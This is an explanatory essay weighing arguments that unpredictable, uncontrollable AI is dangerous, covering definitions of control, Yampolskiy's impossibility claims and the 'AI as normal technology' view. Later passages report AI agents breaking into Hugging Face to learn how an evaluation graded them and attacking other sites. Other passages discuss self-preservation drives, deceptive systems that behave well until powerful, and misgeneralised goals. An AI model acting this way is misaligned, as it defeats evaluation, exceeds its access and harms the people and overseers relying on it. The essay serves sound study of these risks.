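# Are unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems inherently dangerous, and what would controlling them require?

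## What "unpredictable", "uncontrollable" and "dangerous" mean

Developers train a general-purpose AI system, which can do tasks as different as drafting a letter and repairing a program, on large amounts of data instead of writing it rule by rule. The training produces behaviour that nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, states that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control how a model will behave. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of machines in the early decades of computing. Researchers still disagree about how much danger comes from being unable to fully predict or control AI systems.

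Some people hold that a system whose behaviour people can neither predict nor control is dangerous whatever its aims. Others answer that unpredictability and lack of control do no harm by themselves, and that danger depends on what a system can do, what it tends to do and where people use it. People also disagree about what to do if control fails. Some suggest that humans and AI systems might be safe if they had few dealings with each other, while others object that two sides that avoid each other may still expect to gain by attacking. Whether any of these claims is true depends a good deal on what its words mean, and writers on AI use "unpredictable" and "control" in several senses.

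### Unpredictable actions and unpredictable outcomes

A system is predictable if we can say beforehand what it will do. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a study of the terms that experts use, distinguishes this from reliability, which depends on how often the system fails. For example, a car that fails to start on every frosty morning is unreliable but predictable.

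An AI system can be unpredictable in its actions or in their outcome. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability in the first sense. Action unpredictability is the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which actions an intelligent system will take towards its objectives, even when people know what those objectives are. Outcome unpredictability is the inability to predict what state of affairs those actions will bring about. Yampolskiy's examples come from games. The builders of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and of AlphaZero, a later program that plays Go, did not know which move their machine would make next. They could predict that it would try to win, and it did win, so the outcome was fairly predictable even though the moves were not.

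Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with human chess players. A weaker player asked to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can only name the move that looks best to him, and he would name the same move for any other opponent in that position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict Kasparov's moves, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will very likely win.

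Chess makes this sort of prediction look better than it is, though, because everyone knows the goal and the game changes nothing except the board. Yampolskiy notes that in harder cases people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and that most routes to a desirable end have bad side effects. Someone who is sure that an AI system will raise a firm's profits has predicted one feature of the outcome and may have no idea about the rest.

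Both kinds of unpredictability differ from mere randomness. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, notes that the same AI system can give different outputs to the same input. Engineers can reduce this randomness until the answers largely repeat and still be unable to predict how the system will answer a new question. Conversely, each spin of a roulette wheel is random, but a casino can forecast its yearly takings from the wheel quite closely.

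Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. Someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing about the coin when it lands heads, so the toss scores zero. A winning move that the observer had dismissed as a blunder changes their view of the whole position, so it scores high.

Yampolskiy calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its actions, though he grants that they may still predict them better than chance. A system could do what its makers expect 99 times in 100 and still count as unpredictable in his sense. A system also doesn't need superior intelligence to be unpredictable. A program that is weaker than a person overall may search possibilities that people seldom consider, and so find moves that no one foresaw.

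### What it is to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means setting plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieving them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of states any of which would do. This definition excludes goals that are impossible, such as travelling faster than light, and goals that can't be achieved reliably, such as winning the lottery. It also excludes foregone conclusions, so humanity does not control the sunrise by having the goal that the sun should rise, even though that goal is met every morning.

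Chin and colleagues care about whether people achieve their goals. They deliberately avoid speaking of control *over* something, because controlling a particular machine is at most a means to those goals. They give the example of a farmer who manages his fields well and has a splendid harvest, but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control more narrowly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). This definition concerns control of a model, which an engineer can test for. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

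The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues also defines control in terms of a system's behaviour, as the ability to influence it in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system. But it sets a much higher threshold for loss of control, which requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that gives a user a wrong or even threatening answer falls well short of that threshold.

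Whether a case counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Suppose a copy of an old chatbot is running on an untraceable server and has no users. Humans can no longer direct, modify or shut down that copy, so by the Code's test they have lost control of it. If control means setting goals and achieving them, they have lost almost no control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by fake evidence that people have generated with AI. Every model involved may follow its user's instructions and stop when its maker switches it off. The courts can still lose the ability to establish what happened, without any AI system having gained control of anything.

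A workable definition of control is the ability to set attainable goals for a situation and reliably achieve them. When the situation involves AI systems, control includes the ability to correct or stop them. The term "loss of control" is best reserved for the severe case in the Safety Report, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult.

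Short of that condition, control comes in degrees. It also always belongs to someone. Chin and colleagues therefore want any discussion of control to specify who has it and at what level. A driver who misses a turning has lost control of the route but can still reach the destination. If a thief steals a model and runs it, the developer has lost control of that copy and the thief has gained it. Under the Safety Report's definition, the theft would not be a loss of control, since someone is in charge, yet the thief's victims may be in great danger.

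A separate question is how much a person leaves to the machine. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
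- Under aligned control, it relies on a model of the passenger, who probably wants a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It drives to the gym and stops there, because its software has estimated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy reads the list as a gradual handover that ends with the AI in control. But if control means achieving one's goals, moving down the list does not always reduce the passenger's control. A passenger who wants to get out alive has more control in a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder than in one that brakes in the fast lane. Even the trip to the gym need not take control away, provided that the passenger can say "no, take me home" and the car turns round. Yampolskiy does not specify whether the passenger can overrule the car in this way, which matters a great deal in deciding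 who has control.

### An eclipse, a thermostat and a hurricane

Prediction and control are different things, though writers on AI often mention them together. Astronomers can give the date and path of a solar eclipse decades ahead, but nobody can change either. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even though no one has predicted when a child will leave the door open or a cloud will cover the sun. It doesn't need a forecast because it measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. The householder who chose 20 degrees controls the temperature by means of the thermostat. Forecasters can usefully predict a hurricane's track some days ahead but not weeks ahead, and no one can steer it.

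To control a system, one must be able to predict the effects of one's own interventions, but not every disturbance. Whoever installed the thermostat didn't have to foresee every change in the room's temperature, but did have to know that heating warms a room and that the boiler could cope with a cold night. If switching on the boiler sometimes cooled the house, the thermostat would sometimes make a cold house colder.

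Being unpredictable and uncontrollable is neither necessary nor sufficient for being dangerous. Of the examples above, only the hurricane is dangerous, apart from the risk of staring at the sun, and it is also the only one that people can neither predict well nor control. Other cases don't fit that pattern. The curls of smoke above a candle are very hard to predict and nobody steers them, but they hurt no one. An asteroid on course for a city, discovered too late to deflect, would be predictable to the minute and still lethal. A demolition charge is predictable and under its operator's control, but it is still dangerous to stand next to.

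Unlike the smoke, the hurricane has enough energy to wreck a house, and there are houses in its way. Poor prediction and lack of control make this worse, because people have less time to leave and cannot turn the storm away. They make it harder to protect people from the storm, but they are not the source of its power to do harm. The comparison with AI is imperfect in one way that supports the opposing view. An AI system pursuing a goal may find a way around a barrier, whereas a hurricane does not change course in response to a sea wall.

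### Hazard, risk and "inherently"

"Dangerous" can refer to either hazard or risk, which safety specialists keep separate. In the glossary of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A hurricane over empty ocean is a hazard, but it poses little risk to human life unless a ship or a coast is in its path.

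Part of the disagreement about AI comes from confusing whether a system could do harm with how likely and how severe that harm would be. Someone who calls an uncontrolled AI system a hazard is claiming only that it could do harm. That can be true even if a critic is right to reply that it all depends on the system's abilities and surroundings, since the critic is usually talking about the likelihood and severity of the harm.

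Researchers also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm or only a hazard. Barrett and colleagues report the more common view that losing control puts a system in a hazardous state from which harm may or may not follow. They also cite Gomez's view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm in its own right, to be prevented whatever else happens. Yampolskiy, though pessimistic about control, writes that losing it need not mean existential risk, only that humans are no longer in charge.

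An "inherently" dangerous system is dangerous just because it is unpredictable and uncontrollable, whatever its abilities, goals or circumstances. The candle smoke shows that not everything unpredictable and uncontrollable is dangerous. Whether all such AI systems are dangerous depends on what "AI system" is taken to mean. If the speaker is picturing a machine that can outplan people and act across the internet, those abilities supply part of the danger, so it isn't inherent in this sense. On Gomez's view, loss of control is enough by itself to make a system dangerous, but the harm is psychological, which is very different from the deaths most people have in mind when they call AI dangerous.

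### From one system to a population

All these definitions are easiest to apply to a single machine, but people use many AI systems at once, including copies and variants of the same model, and these may interact. Together they make up an AI population. Yampolskiy expects several AIs to be harder to make safe than one, and regards the case of a lone superintelligence as a simplification. He also cites a "global" version of the control problem, which requires that *no* advanced AI escape human control, because a single escape might pose a threat. Whether it would depends on what the escaped AI could do and on whether the rest of the population would help, ignore or hinder it.

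Having many AI systems can make their behaviour easier or harder to predict. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, and a large population of AI systems might be predictable in aggregate in a similar way if the systems acted independently. But copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same flaws, and the same input can trigger a flaw in all of them on the same day. Interaction between systems also adds behaviour that no test of a single system would reveal. Rahwan and Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, observe that some behaviour of complex AI agents appears only when they interact with the world and one another.

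Controlling each AI system also doesn't guarantee control over what many systems do together. In a traffic jam, every driver controls a working car, but none of them can get the jam moving. Similarly, each user could control their own AI system while nobody could direct or stop the systems' combined effects.

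## The argument that unpredictable, uncontrollable AI is dangerous in itself

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, at a baffling speed. He also thought that people want such machines to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but cannot fully have both. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

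Good's proviso allows for a solution. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says it took him almost a decade to conclude that there is none. He argued in a 2019 paper that people cannot predict a system smarter than themselves, and in a 2020 paper that they cannot fully control one. The title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, includes both claims. According to The Singju Post (2026), he argued in an April 2026 interview that humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any person, and should turn to narrow AI instead. In September he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause in development would not be enough and that people should never build general superintelligence. He compared hoping to control it to hoping for perpetual motion, since its builders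 would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however much the system improves itself and whoever tries to hack it.

### The argument step by step

Yampolskiy does not lay out his case as a numbered list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People cannot predict the actions of a system more capable than they are.
2. People cannot fully control what they cannot predict.
3. A highly capable system can cause harm that nobody can reverse.
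4. Most ways of reaching a goal have side effects that people would reject.
5. So a highly capable system is a hazard, whatever its intentions.

The argument doesn't depend on the AI being malicious. A system with the admirable goal of ending road deaths in a city could achieve it by stopping all traffic, including ambulances.

The conclusion is only that such a system could do harm, but Yampolskiy often says that it almost certainly will. The show notes to his September interview, The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, mention odds above 99 percent that AI will cause human extinction, and describe the figure as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast. In other words, the figure expresses his beliefs that permanent control is impossible and that extinction would follow, rather than the result of weighing up scenarios.

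### Whether people can predict a smarter system

Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof is close to right if a person must predict every decision from their own judgement. Someone who could always say beforehand what the best engineer in the world would design could design it themselves. But predicting a decision does not always require the ability to make it. A nurse who has worked with a surgeon for years may know that the surgeon will operate rather than wait, without being able to perform the operation or explain the choice. People also predict one another from habits and incentives.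 With a computer program, a person can also run a copy and see what it does. They could then give all the same answers as the machine by reading them out, without becoming any smarter. The proof's mistake is to equate the ability to state a decision with the intelligence that produced it.

Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a sufficiently advanced system may already be dangerous while developers are testing it, so running a copy to find out what it will do is itself risky. This is a serious practical objection to relying on trial runs, but it assumes that the system can do harm from inside a test, which the proof doesn't establish.

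The proof also establishes only that people will get some of a superintelligence's decisions wrong. It doesn't establish how many or which. Yampolskiy himself cites people who expect to predict a good deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that competing superintelligences would behave in some respects as economics predicts, and that people could forecast much about the future from the values their builders gave them. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes have predictable large-scale behaviour even though no shortcut can predict their details. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, and he wants safety researchers to find out which.

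So does it matter if people fail to predict every decision, provided that they can predict the important ones? The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to know in which order it will do the rooms, only that it won't fall down the stairs onto the baby. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, agree that safety does not require predicting every output. It requires predicting whether a system's behaviour will lead to an outcome within some acceptable set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. But they think that even this may be impossible to do with certainty, and they argue for it as follows:

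- No intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has thought the matter through.
- A method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system.
- A sufficiently intelligent system could use any such simpler method on itself.
- It would then know the result of its own deliberation in advance, which the first step excludes. So there is no such method.

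Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the first step rests on intuition and that the argument does not rule out predictions that are merely very probable. People make such predictions about themselves all the time; someone can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without deliberating about it. The argument therefore counts against promises of provably safe AI, but leaves open whether people could be 99.9 percent sure that an AI is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept a probabilistic method only if its predictions provably stayed within a set margin of error, and they know of no such method for the kinds of system likely to become generally intelligent.

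Predicting only the important decisions is also difficult because someone has to know which ones they are. An AI agent that orders supplies for a laboratory makes hundreds of routine purchases, and the one that matters may look just like the rest. Failing to predict some decisions is tolerable when the harmful ones stand out or when people can undo them, but much more worrying when neither is true.

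### From unpredictable to uncontrolled

A thermostat keeps a room warm without anyone forecasting the weather, so the second step of the argument can't be true of control in general. Yampolskiy has a better reason for it, based on testing. He told The Great Simplification that the makers of a flight-booking tool can list the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and check for each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. He also argues that a general system, unlike a narrow one, has an infinite range of choices, so no amount of patching can remove all its possible failures.

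This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone. But people also keep control by correcting problems as they arise. If a system reliably stops when told to, its operators don't need to predict its other behavior, as long as they notice problems in time to stop it.

Yampolskiy replies that advanced systems may develop a drive to preserve themselves and prevent people from switching them off. He may be right, but this is a claim about what such systems tend to do, and it doesn't follow from their being unpredictable. If we could predict nothing about a superintelligence, we couldn't predict that it would resist being switched off. Yampolskiy himself holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for almost any further purpose, so his case for pessimism relies on this prediction as well as on unpredictability.

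Yampolskiy also argues more directly against complete control. If someone orders an AI that follows every order literally to "Disobey!", it fails to follow the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He takes this to prove that safe explicit control is impossible. It proves only that no system can carry out every order that someone can put into words. A human soldier couldn't carry out this one either, and nobody needs it carried out. The order falls outside what control covers, which is only attainable goals, because no state of the world would satisfy it.

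### Irreversible harm and unwanted side effects

The claim that a highly capable system can do irreversible harm is where Yampolskiy parts from one of his best-known opponents, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises from both men's interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

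- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can a large number of good AI systems make catastrophic failures recoverable?
- Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it?

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. Among the podcast's guests more widely, Koçak and colleagues found that about two thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk concerned forecasts or causes, and only about a ninth concerned values. They did not try to judge who was right, but their result suggests that evidence could settle much of the dispute. It could not do so if a system were dangerous just by being unpredictable.

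Yampolskiy's claim about side effects, that most of the infinitely many paths to a goal are unsafe, is harder to assess. It seems true, but the danger depends less on how many paths are unsafe than on how the system chooses among them. Most of the physically possible ways to drive from a hotel to an airport are also unsafe, yet taxi passengers arrive without incident because drivers don't choose routes at random.

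Yampolskiy argues that the choice of system, at least, will be close to random. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws about 100, or 1 percent. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, there is only about a 9 percent chance that the first general AI will come from people who designed it for safety. Otherwise humanity will get an arbitrary system from among the easiest to build. But workshop attendance is a poor measure of who cares about safety. Even a company that has never sent anyone to a safety workshop wants a product that does what its customers ask, so it will not pick a system at random.

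The company may still get something other than what it wants. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its makers think they have taught it to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to prefer having red underfoot. When they let it out into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts to paint the ground. This possibility is a much better basis for worrying about side effects than counting paths is. But the worry is about what training makes systems tend to do, and one would have to investigate that system by system.

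### How safe is safe enough

Yampolskiy deliberately considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He compares this with worst-case reasoning in cryptography and other fields, and points out that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. That is right, but simpler systems might be controllable even if a superintelligence is not. Yampolskiy himself says that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between to later work. His argument therefore cannot show that any particular system in use today is beyond control.

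He sets a very demanding standard where extinction is possible: "there is no such thing as partial safety". One reason to take this seriously is that small risks add up. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 percent. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would find and exploit any hole in the defences against it, however small, so safety measures that only probably work are unacceptable.

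When Hunt put this to Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that there is only "good enough" and "not good enough". Another argument for his position is that risks need not add up to near-certainty if they shrink. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk over all future time stays below 2 percent. The total risk therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than systems become more dangerous, which can't be determined from Yampolskiy's standard. A ban on every chance of extinction is also no guide if refusing to build AI carries some chance of extinction too, say from a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Yampolskiy would answer that narrow systems can provide such benefits, which may be true but is another prediction.

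He doesn't always hold to this standard. He told Hunt that efforts to make AI controllable might raise the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, and that this might be better than nothing (Scientific American reports that Hunt preferred "1 in a trillion" and "2 in a trillion"). The two positions are consistent if "no partial safety" is a claim about when to *build* a system, because someone can think a 2 percent chance of survival is better than 1 percent and also think nobody should accept either.

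### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says the burden of proof is on those who claim the control problem is solvable, and that nobody has met it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden on those who want to use the most advanced systems. It seems reasonable that people who want to expose everyone else to a risk should have to show that it is acceptable, as drug companies must before they can sell a drug.

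But deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't settle how much they have to prove. A drug company doesn't have to prove that its drug will never harm anybody. AI developers could not prove perfect safety, and neither could the makers of aeroplanes. Requiring errors to stay within a stated margin is more useful, because a developer could in principle meet that requirement and a regulator could tell whether it had.

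Yampolskiy also claims that *no* possible design for a superintelligence is controllable, a claim that needs its own proof. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, objects that this covers every possible design for a mind, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher quoted in the same paper, thinks that early failure to solve a problem is little evidence that it is impossible to solve. Yampolskiy may be right that developers shouldn't release a system without proof that it is safe, but the lack of proof doesn't show that safety is impossible.

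### One AI or many

Yampolskiy holds that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. This follows if safety means that every system must behave. Ten independent systems that each have a 95 percent chance of staying safe have only about a 60 percent chance of all staying safe.

LeCun's reply, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, is that some AI systems will protect people from others. An AI that tries to manipulate somebody will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. Adding protective systems would then reduce the risk. If ten of them each miss half of all attacks, independently of one another, fewer than one attack in 1,000 gets past them all.

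This depends on whether the AI systems are independent. Ten copies of one model may all miss the same attack, and they may also side with the attacker. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the AI agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, cooperated easily because they were clones of each other. But his general claim is too strong, and it conflicts with his own suggestion that researchers look into replacing a single all-powerful AI with a collection of narrow ones, each of which would be easier to control (Yampolskiy). A larger AI population can be safer or more dangerous than a single system, depending on how much its members have in common and whether any of them can do irreparable damage alone.

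### What makes an uncontrolled system dangerous

Yampolskiy grants that people could lose control to AI without facing extinction. He gives the example of a baby, which doesn't control its parents but is far safer with them than without them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he describes a bleaker version, in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. Many people would hate to live like that, and it would be a great loss even if nobody died. But this is a different kind of harm from extinction, and an argument that AI will cause one isn't automatically an argument that it will cause the other. Yampolskiy also sees a benefit in uncontrollability, because malicious people won't be able to fully exploit AI either.

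The argument first needs a premise about ability to get from "uncontrolled" to "dangerous". Yampolskiy supplied one in his September interview. He said that people have never managed to create a safe human being, because any employee may steal and any spouse may cheat. Societies cope, he argued, because people are about equally powerful, so a group can restrain an individual. A machine "a million times smarter" would end that balance (The Great Simplification). On this account, the new danger comes from the gap in power, since people have always been unpredictable and imperfectly controlled.

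The argument also needs a premise about what the system will tend to do. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, say that greater intelligence is not a threat if the system strives only to help people achieve their own goals. Yampolskiy could answer that the system will probably strive for something else, but he would then need evidence about how training goes wrong. Or he could answer that nobody knows what it will strive for. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* gives the second answer. It says autonomous machines might turn out benevolent, indifferent or harmful, and argues that since people can't find out which until they have built them, they should not build them until they are certain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise call a system unsafe if nobody knew that it was safe before its release, even if it never hurts anyone.

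The argument is most defensible when it treats ignorance of what an AI system will do as a reason for caution. This holds only if the system might be able to do something terrible and people might be unable to stop it in time. Similarly, it is foolish to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, even though it may be harmless, because some mushrooms can damage the liver, but people don't take the same care with an unfamiliar pebble.

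*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that unpredictability amplifies every other AI risk, because people who don't see an ability coming have no defence ready when it arrives. In 2021 forecasters expected AI systems to reach 57.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the systems reached 67.5 percent. The forecasters misjudged what systems would be *able* to do, whereas Yampolskiy's proof concerns what a system will choose to do. Such errors also aren't inevitable. Jacob Steinhardt, who had organised the forecasting contest, was much less surprised by a later MMLU score of 86.4 percent, which was at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

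## The argument that danger depends on more than unpredictability and lack of control

Yampolskiy's argument needs premises about what an AI system can do and what it will tend to do. People who reject his conclusion have at least four arguments: people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it; harm depends on a system's abilities, tendencies and surroundings; an AI whose goals match people's could be safe without anyone controlling it; and control creates dangers of its own. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they lead to quite different advice.

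### Unpredictable moves, predictable wins

When people think about an agent much more capable than they are, they become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of where those actions will lead. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once submitted a story about an intelligence greater than any human one, and the editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. No writer could know exactly what such a character would do.

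Arbital explains this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue. Suppose you play against it and, before each of its moves, assign a probability to every legal move. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 percent. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but your forecast of the game is very different, because Deep Blue will almost certainly beat you, while RandomBlue will eventually give away its queen.

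A surprising move also affects your prospects differently in the two games. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, your prospects improve because the random draw has probably landed on a poor move, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue makes them worse. Deep Blue rated that move above all the ones you preferred, and its ratings are better than yours.

You can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves because you know Deep Blue is trying to win. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out every possible game from the move probabilities alone, but everyone else has to rely on knowing the machine's goal. Sometimes people can recognise an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Arbital suggests that explorers who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power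 was for.

This is a good answer to the claim that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own, but it works best for very capable agents. If a chess program beats you about half the time, you can't predict its moves or the result. A mediocre AI agent may therefore be harder to predict than an excellent one.

But the prediction that Deep Blue will win is comforting only to someone who wants it to win, not to an opponent who predicts it and is about to lose. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an introductory answer, applies this to a superintelligence with the wrong goals. People could predict that it would succeed but not how, so they couldn't foresee the side effects and would struggle to stop it. Greater ability makes a system achieve its goals more reliably, which helps if the goals are good and does harm if they are bad.

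So the argument depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to choose its moves, but developers who train a general-purpose system don't write such a rule. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results of its past actions, but several goals may fit the same record. The robot that seemed to have learned to solve labyrinths had actually learned to seek out red floors, and both goals fit its record until it got some paint. People may not need to predict a system's every action, but that makes knowing its goal more important.

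### Ability, tendency and opportunity

An AI system does harm only if it has the ability, the tendency and the opportunity. The tendency may be its own, or it may act harmfully because a user asks. Opportunity means that it has access to something it can damage and that defences don't stop it. A model that can write malicious software but runs on an isolated computer lacks the opportunity. A clumsy program that controls a hospital's drug pumps has so much opportunity that it could do harm with very little ability. On this analysis, unpredictability mostly means not knowing a system's tendencies, and losing control removes one of the limits on its opportunity. Neither is enough to cause harm unless all three conditions are met.

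Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made a prominent case for concentrating on opportunity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can limit how much power AI systems have. For example, a company can give a system access only to the files it needs, or make its actions reversible. People who fear superintelligence, by contrast, expect growing capability to bring more power and eventually loss of control. They doubt that anyone can prevent the gain in power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system will have the right goals.

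*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that calling AI "normal" does not mean it is harmless or predictable. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI with electricity and the industrial revolutions. He expects its effects to take decades because many bottlenecks stand between a new capability and its consequences, good or bad.

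Their example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into giving away a password, shows why they don't expect changes to the model to make AI safe. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, and the harm comes from what the fraudster does with the email. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest marketers, whereas an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

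Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Partly for this reason they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show there was never any risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers early in 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the real chance was either 0 or 100 percent, and further measurements could settle which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be one in the next decade.

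That seems a fair description of the uncertainty, but it gives little reason to relax. The asteroid 2024 YR4 deserved attention even before the measurements came in.

The story of the robot also assumes that a faulty system shows its faults early and gains power only when people give it more. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to misbehave. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect it. But in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that human attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. They say the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. An AI system that broke into other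 people's computers wouldn't have to wait for adoption either.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view was tested in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They responded that September in their newsletter with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the attack, so they don't take it as a sign that AI is beyond control. But they also write that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

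In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to control AI mainly because of market forces, with some help from regulation, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. Now they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies govern themselves, to end their habit of moving fast and breaking things. They say new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, but they remain "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

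The attack raises a problem for the story of the paperclip robot. The agents attacked a real company while they were still being tested, the stage when faults are supposed to be found without causing harm. Testing a system in a less critical setting first protects people only if the system can't get out of that setting.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the damage might have been far greater if the agents had picked a more critical target with weaker security. Agents have also attacked a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, again without significant damage, but 80,000 Hours doesn't think people can count on that in future, especially as developers have already trained far more capable systems. This argument accepts that harm depends on opportunity, but holds that it was lucky the agents' opportunities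 so far have led to so little harm.

Ability, tendency and opportunity also affect each other. A capable system can create its own opportunities, as OpenAI's agents did when they got access to the internet. In a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

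The analysis is right about what harm requires, but it is reassuring only if people can keep limiting a system's opportunities to cause harm as its abilities grow. Restrictions that contain a weak system are less likely to contain a more capable one.

### Aligned but not controlled

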